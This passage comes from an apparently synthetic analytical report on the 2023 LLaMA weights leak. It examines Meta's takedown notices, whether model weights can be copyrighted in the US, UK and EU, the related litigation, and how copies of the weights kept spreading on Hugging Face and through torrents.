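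### Where Meta is not known to have acted

The weights, or directions to them, were available in several other places in March 2023. Meta's known actions compare as follows.

| Place | What people could get there | Meta's known action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own server | Weights, through the leaked link | Probably shut off the link on 5 March | Presser switched to a mirror |
| Hugging Face | Weights | Takedown requests, 6 March | Hugging Face removed the copies named |
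| llama-dl and its forks | Download script and torrent link | Notice to GitHub, 20 March | GitHub disabled 403 repositories and later restored llama-dl |
| Presser's mirror on Cloudflare R2 | Weights | None | |
| The torrent and its trackers | Weights | None | |
| Meta's own GitHub page | Torrent link in a user's proposal | None by 25 March | |

The most surprising gap in Meta's takedown requests is the mirror hosted by Cloudflare. Meta could have broken llama-dl and all its unaltered forks at once by getting Cloudflare to delete one set of files, because every copy of the script depended on them. This would also have broken copies outside GitHub, such as the one in a project history by theshawwn (2023) that somebody keeps on a private server. Cloudflare is an established company that Meta could have contacted as easily as Hugging Face.

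Meta may have complained to Cloudflare privately. Or its contractor, OpSec, may have searched for web pages that named LLaMA, found llama-dl and never checked where the script led. This second explanation is only a guess, but it fits the letter, which shows no sign that OpSec had read the script.

Meta had fewer parties to send takedown requests to for the torrents. It could have complained to the operators of trackers, the servers that help people sharing a torrent find one another. Presser's torrent link named one tracker. But torrent programs can usually find other users without a tracker, so a successful complaint might have achieved little. There is no record of Meta approaching 4chan either.

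Four days after GitHub disabled llama-dl, Meta had still not responded to the proposal on its own GitHub page to add the torrent link, though it could have closed the proposal without anyone's permission.

GitHub's archive contains no other known notice from Meta about LLaMA. Because GitHub publishes the notices it accepts, this is reasonable evidence that it did not act on another one. It is weaker evidence that Meta never sent one, since the archive would not include a notice that GitHub rejected as incomplete.

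Meta is not known to have sued anyone over the leak, including Presser, the people who uploaded the weights to Hugging Face and the unidentified person who posted the torrent. Presser had expected Meta to take legal action only against people who made money from LLaMA. In his instructions he compared the model to StyleGAN, an image generator that Nvidia had also released for non-commercial use. The art website Artbreeder had used it anyway, and Nvidia "never seemed to care enough to go after them". But he warned that anyone who charged for access to LLaMA should not be surprised "when Facebook's lawyers come knocking". OpSec complained about him two weeks later, although he was charging nothing. In 2026 Meta emailed a legal notice directly to the Heretic software project, which then removed its modified Llama models, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*.

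## Did Meta hold a copyright in the weights?

Meta probably held no copyright in the weights in the United States, although no court there or elsewhere appears to have decided who, if anyone, owns the copyright in a model's weights. Meta's takedown requests depended on such a copyright. If nobody could own one in LLaMA's weights, the people who uploaded them to Hugging Face did not infringe copyright, and Presser's script on GitHub pointed to numbers that copyright law allowed anyone to copy.

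### What US copyright protects

US copyright covers original works of authorship recorded in a lasting form. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a work is original only if its author created it independently and with at least a little creativity, and that hard work is no substitute. Rural, a telephone company, had compiled its customers' names and numbers into a directory, but listing them alphabetically was not creative, so a rival could copy them. The millions of dollars Meta spent on training therefore do not support its claim to copyright in the weights.

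The author also has to be human. The US Copyright Office applied this rule to AI in guidance published on 16 March 2023, four days before Meta's contractor wrote to GitHub. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2025 against Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who named a machine as the sole author of a picture. That ruling doesn't quite settle whether Meta held a copyright, because Meta could name its researchers as the authors.

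Copyright does not cover facts, ideas, procedures, systems or methods of operation, however creative they are. It also excludes wording that "merges" with an idea, which happens when the idea can be expressed in so few ways that owning the words would mean owning the idea. In 1967 an appeals court refused to protect the rules of a simple sweepstake for this reason.

### Applying the tests to a list of numbers

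A model's weights start out as random numbers. Training software repeatedly adjusts every weight w to reduce L, the error in the model's predictions, by a rule of this kind:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

The last term measures how much the error would change if that weight rose slightly. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. Meta trained the largest LLaMA by applying a more elaborate version of this rule about 350,000 times. Its researchers chose the learning rate, the design of the model and the training text, but they did not choose any of the 65 billion resulting weights and could not have predicted them.

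Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think this rules out copyright in most cases. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), they compare training a model to typing a prompt into an image generator. The Copyright Office likens a prompt to the instructions a client gives a commissioned artist, who then decides how to carry them out. Henderson and Lemley argue that researchers have no more control over the result than the client does, and perhaps less, because they pick the data and the method but an algorithm sets the values.

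The other main argument against copyright in weights is that they are functional. Weights determine how a model turns an input into an output, which makes them look like a procedure or a method of operation, and copyright protects neither. Copyright does protect computer programs, which are also functional, but courts exclude the parts that a program's function dictates before considering what someone has copied. This leaves the programmer's own choices, such as how to organise the code. If a court applied the same test to LLaMA's weights, it is hard to see what would be left to protect.

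The merger rule applies less clearly. *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, a post on the blog of the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, argues that each weight is a simple instruction that can only take the form of a number, so its expression and its function merge. This is true of a single weight but less convincing for a whole file, because a vast number of different files would work identically. Anyone can reorder the thousands of internal units in each layer of LLaMA, moving the attached weights to match, without changing what the model computes. But this doesn't give Meta a copyright, because nobody at Meta chose the ordering in its file, which came from the random numbers the weights started as.

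The weights are not plainly facts either. They reflect statistical patterns in the training text, but a second training run with different starting numbers would have produced different weights. The lack of a human author is a bigger obstacle for Meta than the facts rule or the merger rule.

### The best case for Meta

Meta's best argument for copyright under US law is probably a comparison between the weights and a photograph. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer, Napoleon Sarony, had chosen the pose, costume and lighting, even though a camera made the image. Like the weights, a digital photograph is a file of numbers that nobody chose one by one.

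Meta's researchers also made choices about the training text. According to the LLaMA paper, they took 67% of it from a filtered archive of web pages, 15% from another collection of web pages, and 4.5% each from Wikipedia, books and code on GitHub. They used software to discard web pages that did not resemble the ones Wikipedia cites. They trained the model on the books and Wikipedia articles about twice, and on most of the web pages about once.

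However, Meta's choices aren't visible in LLaMA's weights the way Sarony's are in his portrait. For example, nobody can open the weights and see that books made up 4.5% of the training text. Meta's choices were also mostly meant to make the model work better, so they count as engineering more than expression. A judge who compared the researchers to photographers might still find enough creativity, since copyright requires very little.

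Another argument for copyright compares the weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Copying a program's object code can infringe copyright even though hardly anyone can read it, and people who download weights copy them just as exactly. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code translates something a programmer wrote. Training does not translate any text that Meta's staff wrote. The code they did write is a separate work, which Meta had released under an open-source licence.

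Meta could also call the weights a compilation. Someone who selects and arranges other people's material can own a copyright in the selection if it is creative enough. Henderson and Lemley doubt that scraping whatever is on the internet qualifies, but Meta chose LLaMA's mixture of training data more deliberately, so this objection is weaker here. Their stronger objection is that owning the selection would not mean owning the model, because a model rarely resembles its dataset closely enough to count as a version of it.

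Claiming copyright in the weights as a compilation would have been awkward for Meta. Authors who sue AI companies often argue that a model stores their work in another form, and Meta's claim would have helped them make that case.

Meta might have a stronger claim to copyright in Britain. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a literary work that a computer generates without a human author can have copyright, which lasts 50 years. The law treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for creating the work as its author, and Meta clearly made the arrangements for training LLaMA. Meta would still have to show that the weights were a literary work, a category that includes computer programs and tables. It would also have to show that they were original, a requirement that fits awkwardly with a work that has no human author. The British government raised the possibility of abolishing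 the rule in a consultation it opened in December 2024.

The European Union has a separate database right, which rewards a kind of investment that US copyright does not. For 15 years, the maker of a database can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of it. The Wolters Kluwer post argues that a file of weights could qualify as a database because it is a collection of independent values that a computer can look up one by one. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted "database" broadly enough to include a topographical map.

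The maker must have invested in collecting or presenting existing material. Money spent on creating the material doesn't count, and training appears to create the weights. The post suggests that training instead organises information already in the text, which is at least arguable. It also suggests that the weights already existed because they are only numbers. Every number in every database already existed in that sense, so this argument would mean that nobody ever creates the numbers in a database.

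In any case, only makers based in the EU can hold the right, and Meta Platforms, the company named in the notice to GitHub, is American. British or European rights would also have been little use for a DMCA notice, which concerns only US copyright.

### What Meta could have used instead of copyright

Without a copyright, Meta would have needed another legal claim, and none of the likely ones would have applied to everyone who had the files. The table is based on the assumption that an approved applicant leaked the files.

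| Claim | Against the applicant | Against people who used the leaked link | Against people who used the torrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of the licence | Good | None | None |
| Computer misuse | Weak | Arguable | None |
| Getting around an access control | Weak | Only if the weights have copyright | None |
| Trade secrecy | Arguable | Arguable at first | Weak, and weaker as copies spread |

A contract binds only the people who agree to it. The applicant would have broken the licence by passing on the files, but people who found the torrent on 4chan had never agreed to it. Henderson and Lemley point out that this limits every licence for downloadable weights, because people often re-upload models with the terms changed or missing.

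Even a contract claim by Meta against the applicant might have run into "preemption", the rule that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims equivalent to copyright claims. US appeals courts disagree about how far this rule applies to contracts. In 1996, one court upheld a ban on the commercial use of a database, and Henderson and Lemley expect courts that follow that decision to enforce non-commercial terms for model weights too. In 2022, another court rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius, which had tried to stop Google from copying lyrics that Genius did not own.

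The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that people do not break it merely by misusing information they are entitled to access. Henderson and Lemley conclude that violating a model's terms of use isn't hacking, and the same reasoning would protect an applicant whom Meta had allowed to download LLaMA. Presser was at greater legal risk because he used a link that Meta had issued to somebody else. Henderson and Lemley accept that sharing passwords to avoid paying for a site might break the law, and a leaked link is similar. But a hacking claim would have covered only the few hours when the link worked.

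The DMCA's ban on getting around access controls protects only copyrighted works. If the weights were not copyrighted, Meta could not have used the ban to protect them.

Trade secrecy suits weights better than copyright does, because it requires neither an author nor creativity. It protects information that is valuable because others don't have it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers has a good claim. Meta had sent complete copies to outside researchers, so it would have had to argue that they had in effect promised secrecy by accepting its licence.

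Publication usually destroys a trade secret, even if the person who published it had no right to. The group that licensed the encryption on DVDs tried to stop Andrew Bunner from posting a program that broke it. In 2004, a California appeals court refused to uphold an order against him because the program had already spread so widely that it was probably no longer a secret. Meta could still have demanded damages from the person who leaked LLaMA, if it knew who that was. But it sent its first known takedown request four days after the torrent appeared on 4chan, and by then it would have struggled to persuade a court that the weights were still secret.

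### Presser's draft, argument by argument

The four arguments in Presser's draft counter-notice vary a lot in quality.

More than four-fifths of LLaMA's training text came from web pages, and most of those are under copyright. The worst argument against Meta's copyright in the weights is that nobody could own the model because most of its training data was "already in the public domain". People who argue this confuse text that anyone can read with text that anyone can copy. Even if the data had been in the public domain, the conclusion wouldn't follow, since a new translation of Homer has its own copyright although the poems are in the public domain.

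There was a better argument about the training data, though it was nearly the opposite one. US law denies copyright to any part of a work that uses other people's copyrighted material unlawfully. Presser could have argued that Meta had used copyrighted books without permission, and so could not hold a copyright in what it made from them. That argument would have been uncomfortable for him because he had created Books3. Meta would have replied that training was lawful and that the weights did not contain the books.

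The draft also claimed that LLaMA was made of facts and ideas, which copyright does not protect. But copyright does protect the way facts are expressed, as in an encyclopedia. Part of the argument was about the text LLaMA produces, which Meta had not mentioned in its notice. The merger argument has the weakness described earlier, that many different files would do the same job.

The remaining argument, that the weights were functional and the product of mathematical algorithms, is much better. Henderson and Lemley made the same point two years later. But the draft left out probably the strongest objection, that the weights had no human author, although the Copyright Office had published its guidance two weeks earlier.

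### Why a doubtful claim can still work

A host that removes material promptly keeps its safe harbour whether or not the complaint is valid. The DMCA also protects the host from lawsuits by the uploader, even if the material turns out to be lawful, as long as the host acts in good faith and follows the counter-notice procedure.

Leaving the material up is riskier. If a host thought there was a 5% chance of a court awarding Meta the maximum of $150,000 for one work, its expected loss would be $7,500, plus the cost of lawyers to argue an unsettled point of law. Hugging Face and GitHub earned little or nothing from any one free page.

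The risk was probably greater in 2023 than it is now. In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), the Supreme Court narrowed when a company is liable for other people's infringements. Copyhype (2026), a blog about copyright law, quotes lawyers who expect copyright owners to rely more on claims of direct infringement as a result. The ruling matters most for a project like llama-dl, because GitHub could hardly have infringed Meta's copyright directly by hosting a script that contained no copy of the weights.

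Meta could also send a DMCA notice without registering a copyright, whereas the owner of an American work usually has to apply for registration before suing. To sue over LLaMA, Meta would first have had to ask the Copyright Office to register a file of numbers, days or weeks after the Office had said it would not register material made by a machine without a human author. Meta could have sued even if the Office had refused, but it would have started at a disadvantage.

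A dispute like this reaches a judge only if someone is willing to pay for the lawsuit, and a developer that lost could face a ruling that it had no copyright in any of its models. Henderson and Lemley add that AI companies make unsympathetic plaintiffs when they are defending their own copying in other lawsuits. They knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its terms on responsible use. Terms that a court might not enforce can still influence companies that use a model, since a company may choose to obey them rather than pay for a lawsuit it would probably win.

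Henderson and Lemley also write that Meta eventually gave up on takedowns as LLaMA spread and people began contesting them. This fits with GitHub later restoring llama-dl. But they cite only Meta's notice to GitHub as evidence, which could not show why Meta stopped.

The penalty for abusing the takedown system is modest. Under section 512(f) of the copyright statute, anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice or counter-notice must compensate the people it harms, including for their legal costs, but there is no fixed fine. Such cases are hard to win because the misrepresentation must be knowing. In *Lenz v. Universal*, a federal appeals court held that a sender who honestly believes the material infringes is not liable, even if the belief is unreasonable.

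Diebold, a maker of voting machines, agreed to pay $125,000 in 2004 after a judge found that it had sent takedown notices about leaked emails when it must have known that copyright did not protect some of what people had posted. Meta was in a much safer position. No court had ruled on whether copyright protects model weights, so its contractor could honestly believe that Meta held a copyright in them.

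### Meta as a defendant

Meta also had to defend itself against a copyright claim over LLaMA. In July 2023, four months after the leak, the novelist Richard Kadrey, the comedian Sarah Silverman and another author sued the company for copying their books to train the model. The LLaMA paper had named Presser's Books3 as a source of training data, and Meta admitted in January 2024 that it had used parts of the collection.

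The authors also argued that LLaMA was itself a derivative work of their books, as Knowing Machines' *Kadrey v. Meta* describes. Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed this claim in November 2023. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta, 2023* (2026), he left only the claim that Meta had infringed by copying the books for training, which Meta had not yet asked him to dismiss.

Meta won on that claim in June 2025, by then against thirteen authors. Chhabria found that training was a "highly transformative" use of the books, which counts in favour of fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. But he stressed that the ruling was narrow, writing that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments", as Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge* reported. He repeated the point in March 2026, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern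 District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Fourth Amended Complaint* (2026), explaining that Meta had won because the authors' lawyers had produced no meaningful evidence that the copying harmed the market for the books. In June 2026 the authors asked him to let them appeal, according to MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026).

Meta's use of other people's books without permission does not legally contradict its claim to a copyright in the result. A parodist can borrow from a song under fair use and still own the parody. If Meta's use of the books was fair, that defeats the argument that Meta cannot own LLaMA because it built it unlawfully, but it does not give the weights the human author that copyright requires. Some people also see hypocrisy in Meta's two positions, which is a fair criticism. Henderson and Lemley make a similar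 complaint about AI companies that scrape the web and forbid others to train on their models' output.

The rest of the case is about the authors' allegation that Meta uploaded pirated books to other people while downloading them through BitTorrent. In March 2026 Chhabria reluctantly let them add a claim that Meta had helped those people infringe. Meta has argued that any uploading was part of a fair use, because sharing is "an inherent characteristic of the BitTorrent protocol", according to Van der Sar, in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*. This sharing had also kept LLaMA available after Meta shut off the leaked link. The parties still dispute whether Meta could have avoided uploading, and in September 2026 a magistrate judge ordered Meta to hand over records of the commands typed on the servers it had used for torrenting.

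The authors' next main brief is due on 11 December 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Chhabria will hear arguments in February 2027. The first trial, in a related case brought by the publisher Entrepreneur Media, is due to begin on 3 May, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026). Makers of adult films are also suing Meta, alleging that it torrented their work to train AI. The judge refused to dismiss that suit in June 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2026). None of these cases depends on whether Meta owns its models' weights.

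### Copies inside the weights

European judges have come closer to the subject, but they considered whether a model's weights contain copies of other people's work, which is a separate question from who owns the weights. A court could find that a model contains a copy of a song and also that nobody holds a copyright in the model as a whole.

In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German music-rights society, against OpenAI. It found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, because simple prompts could make the models reproduce them. The same month, the High Court in London rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. It held that the model was not an "infringing copy" because the model had never stored any of the pictures, according to A&O Shearman's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in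 the UK*.

The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* calls the two rulings directly contradictory, but the evidence explains part of the difference. The Munich court had seen the models output the lyrics, while the London court had no evidence of a memorised picture, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Lawsuits v. AI Companies* (2026) notes. The Getty decision was under appeal in February 2026. On 31 July, the Munich court issued a preliminary ruling on the same subject in a case against Suno, a music generator. *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?* (2026) advises developers to treat the model file itself as a possible copyright risk.

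## Did the notices make the weights harder to get?

Meta's notices got particular pages taken down, but LLaMA's weights did not stay hard to get. By July 2023 the instructions for a popular chat program recommended downloading all four sizes from Hugging Face, the first site Meta had complained to. In the summer of 2026 people could still get the 7B and 65B models there. The notices may have slowed some people down, discouraged others from uploading copies, or drawn attention to the leak, but nobody seems to have measured how the weights spread at the time.

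### Copies on Hugging Face

The 7B model probably never left Hugging Face. The user dustydecapod uploaded it to the decapoda-research account on 5 March 2023, the day before Meta's request. *decapoda-research-llama-7B-hf* (baffo32, 2023) is a later copy of that upload, including its history of changes. On 8 March, dustydecapod replaced an unreliable conversion of the files with a new one, and on 9 March updated the settings. The original was up on 30 May, twelve weeks after the request, when linhvu (2023) duplicated it as *decapoda-research-llama-7b-hf*.

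Hugging Face's staff had a chance to notice decapoda-research's account. They posted Meta's complaint in *Legal issue(s)*, a public discussion about one of the copies Meta wanted removed, and invited the uploader and Meta to reply. The uploader answered that the copy was "merely a dataset dump" and suggested that the staff might be interested in two others, decapoda-research's copy of the 65B model and a repository called ricecake/LLaMA. Hugging Face was already holding a related discussion at ricecake/LLaMA, so Meta's complaint probably covered at least two repositories. A host generally has to remove what a notice identifies but doesn't have to search for other copies, which may be why decapoda-research's 7B copy survived.

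New copies appeared after both notices. Someone called jeffwan published a copy of the 7B model on 27 March, a week after the notice to GitHub, according to *llama-7b-hf* (Featherless, 2023), a listing on a commercial service that runs models for customers. On 4 April, a user called huggyllama started a page for the largest model, *llama-65b* (2023). The same user also posted the smallest model, and the file list on its page, *llama-7b*, shows two weight files totalling 13.48 GB, which is the size of the full, uncompressed model.

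By then, installing LLaMA was becoming routine. text-generation-webui (2023), a program for chatting with a downloaded model in a web browser, has a LLaMA guide dating from 22 April. In the 17 July version, its developers linked to all four sizes of the model on Hugging Face and recommended this route over a torrent, which they also offered. They also explained how to convert the files that "you, a fellow academic, downloaded using Meta's official link", presumably as a joke.

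Some of these copies, or later ones like them, lasted for years. TheBloke's compressed versions of the 65B model, *LLaMA-65B-GGUF*, were still up in July 2026. They use a file format that did not exist until 21 August 2023, so TheBloke must have uploaded them at least five months after the notices. PhilLovesCats converted the 65B model again for newer software, and in September 2026 *LLaMA-1-65B-GGUF* included versions ranging from a heavily compressed 13.7 GB one to one with no loss of quality.

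Both repeat huggyllama's condition that visitors should use the files only if Meta has approved their access and they have lost their own copy or had trouble converting it. The condition seems to depend on trust, since Hugging Face shows commands beside it that download and run the model, with no step for proving Meta's approval. Other uploaders dropped Meta's terms altogether. For example, pinkmanlove labelled a copy of the 65B model, *llama-65b-hf*, with Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use, though Meta had permitted only non-commercial research.

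Meta does not appear to have pursued these copies. Hugging Face publishes a list of the takedown notices it has received, and only one of the 15 entries from June 2022 to July 2024 is from Meta. That entry is the request of 6 March 2023 and has a file attached, so the text of the request may be public after all. Meta could have complained in a way the list does not cover, but huggyllama's page was busy enough that the company could easily have found it.

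### Scripts, installers and torrents

GitHub removed llama-dl and its forks in March 2023, but other download tools remained available. One was *Dalai* (cocktailpeanut, 2023), an installer published on 12 March, eight days before the notice. One command downloaded the 7B model and set up the software to run it, and a second opened a chat page in the browser. *Dalai* combined llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA on ordinary computers, with the download mirror that Shawn Presser had built for llama-dl.

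Dalai was a separate project, not a fork of llama-dl, so the notice did not cover it. It should have kept working after GitHub disabled llama-dl, because the mirror was on Cloudflare's servers and Meta is not known to have complained about it. Dalai's instructions were still online in August 2026, though this doesn't show that the download still worked.

Another tool, pyllama, still had instructions on GitHub in January 2026. Its developers described an "official way" to get the weights, through Meta's application form, and a "community way", using a command that downloaded all four sizes. They also gave a torrent link on pyllama's page in the main public index of Python software. People also kept copies of llama-dl outside GitHub, including an early version of shawwn's instructions and script.

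The torrent was even easier to find, because Meta had left open a pull request, or proposed change, on its own GitHub page that contained the link. Around the second week of March, *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*, a how-to for llama.cpp, gave readers a choice between applying to Meta and using the torrent link in "this cheeky pull request".

There is little evidence about how well the torrents worked after the first few days. CyberScoop reported in March 2023 that they made the model easy to download, and text-generation-webui's developers still listed one in July, with a warning that some of its small tokenizer files were out of date. Nobody can correct a file inside an existing torrent, but the owner of a Hugging Face page can replace one in minutes, as dustydecapod did. For most people, that was probably a better reason to prefer Hugging Face than anything Meta did.

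### What the numbers count

No one seems to have published a count of the people sharing the LLaMA torrents. Even an accurate count would include only the computers that were online with a complete copy at a given moment, and would miss everyone who had finished the download and closed the program.

Hugging Face displays the number of downloads of each model over the previous month. The available readings are all from long after the notices.

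| Copy | Downloads in the previous month | Date of the reading |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, huggyllama | 193,615 | February 2025 |
| 7B, huggyllama | 189,033 | June 2026 |
| 65B, huggyllama | 1,972 | March 2026 or earlier |
| 65B compressed, TheBloke | 168 | July 2026 |
| 65B converted, PhilLovesCats | 270 | September 2026 |

The 7B figures are surprisingly high for such an old model, but they do not measure how many people downloaded it. In early 2025 huggyllama's page listed 590 adapters (small add-ons that work only with the original weights) and 57 web apps that used the model. Such software may download the weights again each time someone sets it up on a new machine. The count also fell by only about 2% in 16 months, which looks more like automated traffic than continuing curiosity about a leak.

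The low 65B figures don't show that the notices worked either. By 2026 anyone could download much better models, and the 65B model is awkward to run. The compressed version that TheBloke recommends takes up 39 GB and needs about 42 GB of memory.

A monthly series running through March 2023 would be far more useful, but Hugging Face does not provide one. For this reason, *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) uses each model's lifetime total, although the aim was to chart the popularity of open models over time.

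*On the Origin of LLMs* (Gao and Gao, 2023) comes closest to a census. It covers the names of all 15,821 text-generation models on Hugging Face on 18 July 2023. The word "llama" occurred 475 times, equal to about 3% of the number of models. "Vicuna" and "alpaca", two models trained from LLaMA, occurred 238 and 190 times. Gao and Gao grouped models into families without opening the files, so the 475 include modified versions and perhaps some unrelated models with similar names. The count shows that LLaMA was widespread on Hugging Face four months after Meta's request, but not how many pages held the original weights.

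Counting names also misses copies that uploaders disguised or did not describe. *Monet* (2026), a study of image generators made for harmful purposes, found 3,820 model files on Hugging Face that served as backups for an archive site called CivArchive. Most of the repositories holding them had no meaningful description, and some people who shared such models altered telltale words to get past keyword filters. Nobody has searched for LLaMA copies in the same way.

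None of these methods counts private copies. Someone who downloaded the weights in March 2023 and moved them to an external drive may appear once in a download total, or not at all. They could have given copies to any number of people since then.

### Did the notices cost people time?

The notices probably made the weights only slightly harder for most people to get. GitHub had disabled llama-dl by 21 March, but people could still use Dalai, the torrent or a copy on Hugging Face, and a web search would have turned up at least one of these within minutes. The best-documented delay came earlier, when Meta's own download link stopped working and people had to wait a little over an hour for Presser's slower mirror.

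Some people must have given up when they hit a dead link, particularly those with only a passing interest. They left no record, so there is no way to tell whether they numbered in the dozens or the thousands.

Even complete download figures would be hard to interpret, because LLaMA became much easier to get and use between the two notices. On 6 March, a newcomer had to download large files and use software that barely worked on an ordinary home computer. Six days later, Dalai handled both the download and the software with one command. Downloads could therefore have risen sharply after the request to Hugging Face even if the request had deterred many people.

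A proper test would need a comparable model that leaked at about the same time and whose developer sent no notices, but there was none. The nearest substitute is the torrent, which Meta isn't known to have complained about. But people who couldn't find a copy on Hugging Face might have turned to the torrent, so the notices could have increased its use.

### Did they put off uploaders?

The notices made some uploaders nervous but didn't stop them. In *LLama 7B Hugging Face model*, which appears to be the page that jeffwan published on 27 March, the uploader promised to delete the weights if they broke "some policies that I don't know". PhilLovesCats wrote, "Please tell me when i have violated your copyright". Both were willing to comply with a complaint but waited to receive one, so a direct message from Meta might have removed both copies.

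TheBloke operated more openly. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave TheBloke a grant for work on language models, and TheBloke thanks the firm by name on the page for the 65B model. Investors of that size employ lawyers, so by late 2023 evidently not everyone considered hosting LLaMA a serious legal risk.

Caution also appears to have moved people from one channel to another. In edmundronald's Hugging Face discussion, *Could someone put this file in a torrent, please?*, one user answered that a torrent existed but that they could not legally link to it there, and directed people to a chat server. Another asked why anybody would want a torrent when Hugging Face was fast, and got the reply, "To prevent Meta DMCAing this repo?" The exchange is anecdotal, but it is what one would expect if people remembered the notices and planned around them.

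Some developers who had modified LLaMA avoided distributing it by publishing delta weights, the differences between their model and the original. These are useless without a copy of LLaMA. Gao and Gao found the word "delta" 52 times in the names they collected. The word may not always have referred to delta weights, and developers could have published them because Meta's licence restricted sharing, whether or not they had heard about the notices.

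Any uploads that the notices prevented would have left no public evidence. If a university laboratory considered posting the weights in March 2023 and its lawyers refused after reading about Hugging Face, nobody outside the laboratory would know. The notices may well have deterred institutions like this while having little effect on people who used pseudonyms, and a few willing uploaders were enough to supply everyone else.

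### Did they advertise the leak?

The notices spread some information about where to find LLaMA. The uploader who answered Hugging Face's staff named two other copies in a public discussion, and Meta may not have known about one of them. Hugging Face's chief executive then publicised the takedown, and Vice reported it. GitHub later published Meta's notice, which included the address of llama-dl. The address was no use while the project was down, but it gave readers a name to search for.

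This kind of backfiring is often called the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. The evidence that it happened to LLaMA is weak. The leak was already news when Meta sent its first request. Presser's announcement of his mirror went viral, but he was responding to the dead download link, not a notice, and much of the interest must have come from people who just wanted the model.

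A rise in searches or downloads just after 6 or 21 March would be better evidence if it exceeded the rise that followed the releases of llama.cpp and Dalai. No published figures are detailed enough to show such a rise. The notices probably attracted some extra attention, mostly from people who already followed AI closely and could have found the weights anyway.

### What a faster response could have changed

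Meta's notices came after the weights had already spread widely.

| Time in 2023 | Event | Time since the 4chan post |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 16:15 UTC | The torrent appears on 4chan | |
| 2 March, 23:05 UTC | A user proposes adding the torrent to Meta's GitHub page | 7 hours |
| 4 March, 16:41 UTC | Another user proposes links to copies on Hugging Face | 2 days |
| 5 March, 08:43 UTC | Presser reports that Meta's download link is dead | 2.7 days |
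| 5 March, 09:58 UTC | Presser's mirror is ready | 2.7 days |
| 6 March | Meta complains to Hugging Face | 3 to 4 days |
| 12 March | Dalai offers installation with one command | 10 days |
| 20 March | Meta's contractor writes to GitHub | More than 17 days |

A complete copy was outside Meta's control before the first of these events, since the leaker must have downloaded the files before sharing them. (If the first torrent held only two of the four models, as one report suggested, the other two followed by the evening of 3 March.) But Meta could probably have traced the approved applicant whose download link was in the torrent, so the leaker's copy may not have been entirely beyond its reach.

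By the night of 4 March, US time, Presser had all four models and was passing them on to strangers through the torrent. Meta knew who he was and could have asked him to delete his copy, but it had no practical way to identify everyone downloading from him and the other people sharing the torrent. Complete copies were almost certainly out of Meta's reach by 5 March, the day before it contacted Hugging Face.

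Meta's best chance to make the weights harder to get was on the first day. Someone posted the torrent link on its GitHub page within seven hours. If staff had opened the torrent immediately, they could have found the leaked download link, shut it off and looked up who had received it. On the evening of 3 March, a user still could not see anyone with the complete set. If the leaker had been the only source of some pieces and had disconnected that day, everyone else's download might have stalled.

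This would have taken a lot of luck. The person who received the link would have had to be the leaker, answer Meta within hours and agree to stop. It would also have required that nobody else had finished the download, which somebody with a fast connection could in principle have done the same day. Meta was also sending complete copies to many other researchers, any of whom could have started another torrent.

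Meta would have achieved less by acting on 3 or 4 March. With the leaked link dead, Presser would have had to wait for the slow torrent, and his mirror might have appeared a day or so later. An earlier notice to GitHub would have made even less difference, because llama-dl did not exist until the night of 4 March.

### What a wider response could have changed

Targeting more of the copies and links would have helped Meta more than acting faster. On 6 March, it could have complained to Hugging Face about every copy, including those of decapoda-research, and to Cloudflare about Presser's mirror, and closed the proposals on its own GitHub page. llama-dl would then have stopped working, and Dalai would have needed another source for the weights. Most newcomers would have been left with the torrent, which was much slower than the mirror.

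The improvement would not have lasted unless Meta kept complaining. Anyone else with the files could have made another mirror as quickly as Presser did. Meta would have needed somebody to search for new copies every day, probably for months. That was feasible on Hugging Face, where most uploaders openly called their copies LLaMA. A few accounts also tend to upload many of the files. In *Monet*, the 3,820 backup files came from 424 accounts, an average of about nine each, so a host could remove several files at once by closing one account.

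Sustained takedown pressure could probably have kept the original weights off Hugging Face, the most convenient site, or at least made them hard to find there. That would have hurt casual users and developers whose software loaded LLaMA from the site automatically. People who used the torrent or already had a copy would hardly have noticed, and uploaders would probably have started to disguise their files, as the people described in *Monet* did.

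Meta would also have been policing many of the researchers and developers it hoped would study and improve its models. On 18 July 2023, it released Llama 2 for anyone to download under a new licence, which left it much less reason to pursue copies of the old model.

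## What was built with the leaked weights, and did the predicted harms follow?

Within a month of the leak, programmers had LLaMA running on laptops, and university groups had turned it into chatbots for a few hundred dollars. The best-documented misuse of the first LLaMA is sexual role-play. Some people feared a wave of personalised spam, which is hard to confirm or rule out. Some of the most important work probably didn't depend on the leak, because Meta had already given the weights to thousands of researchers.

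### LLaMA on a laptop

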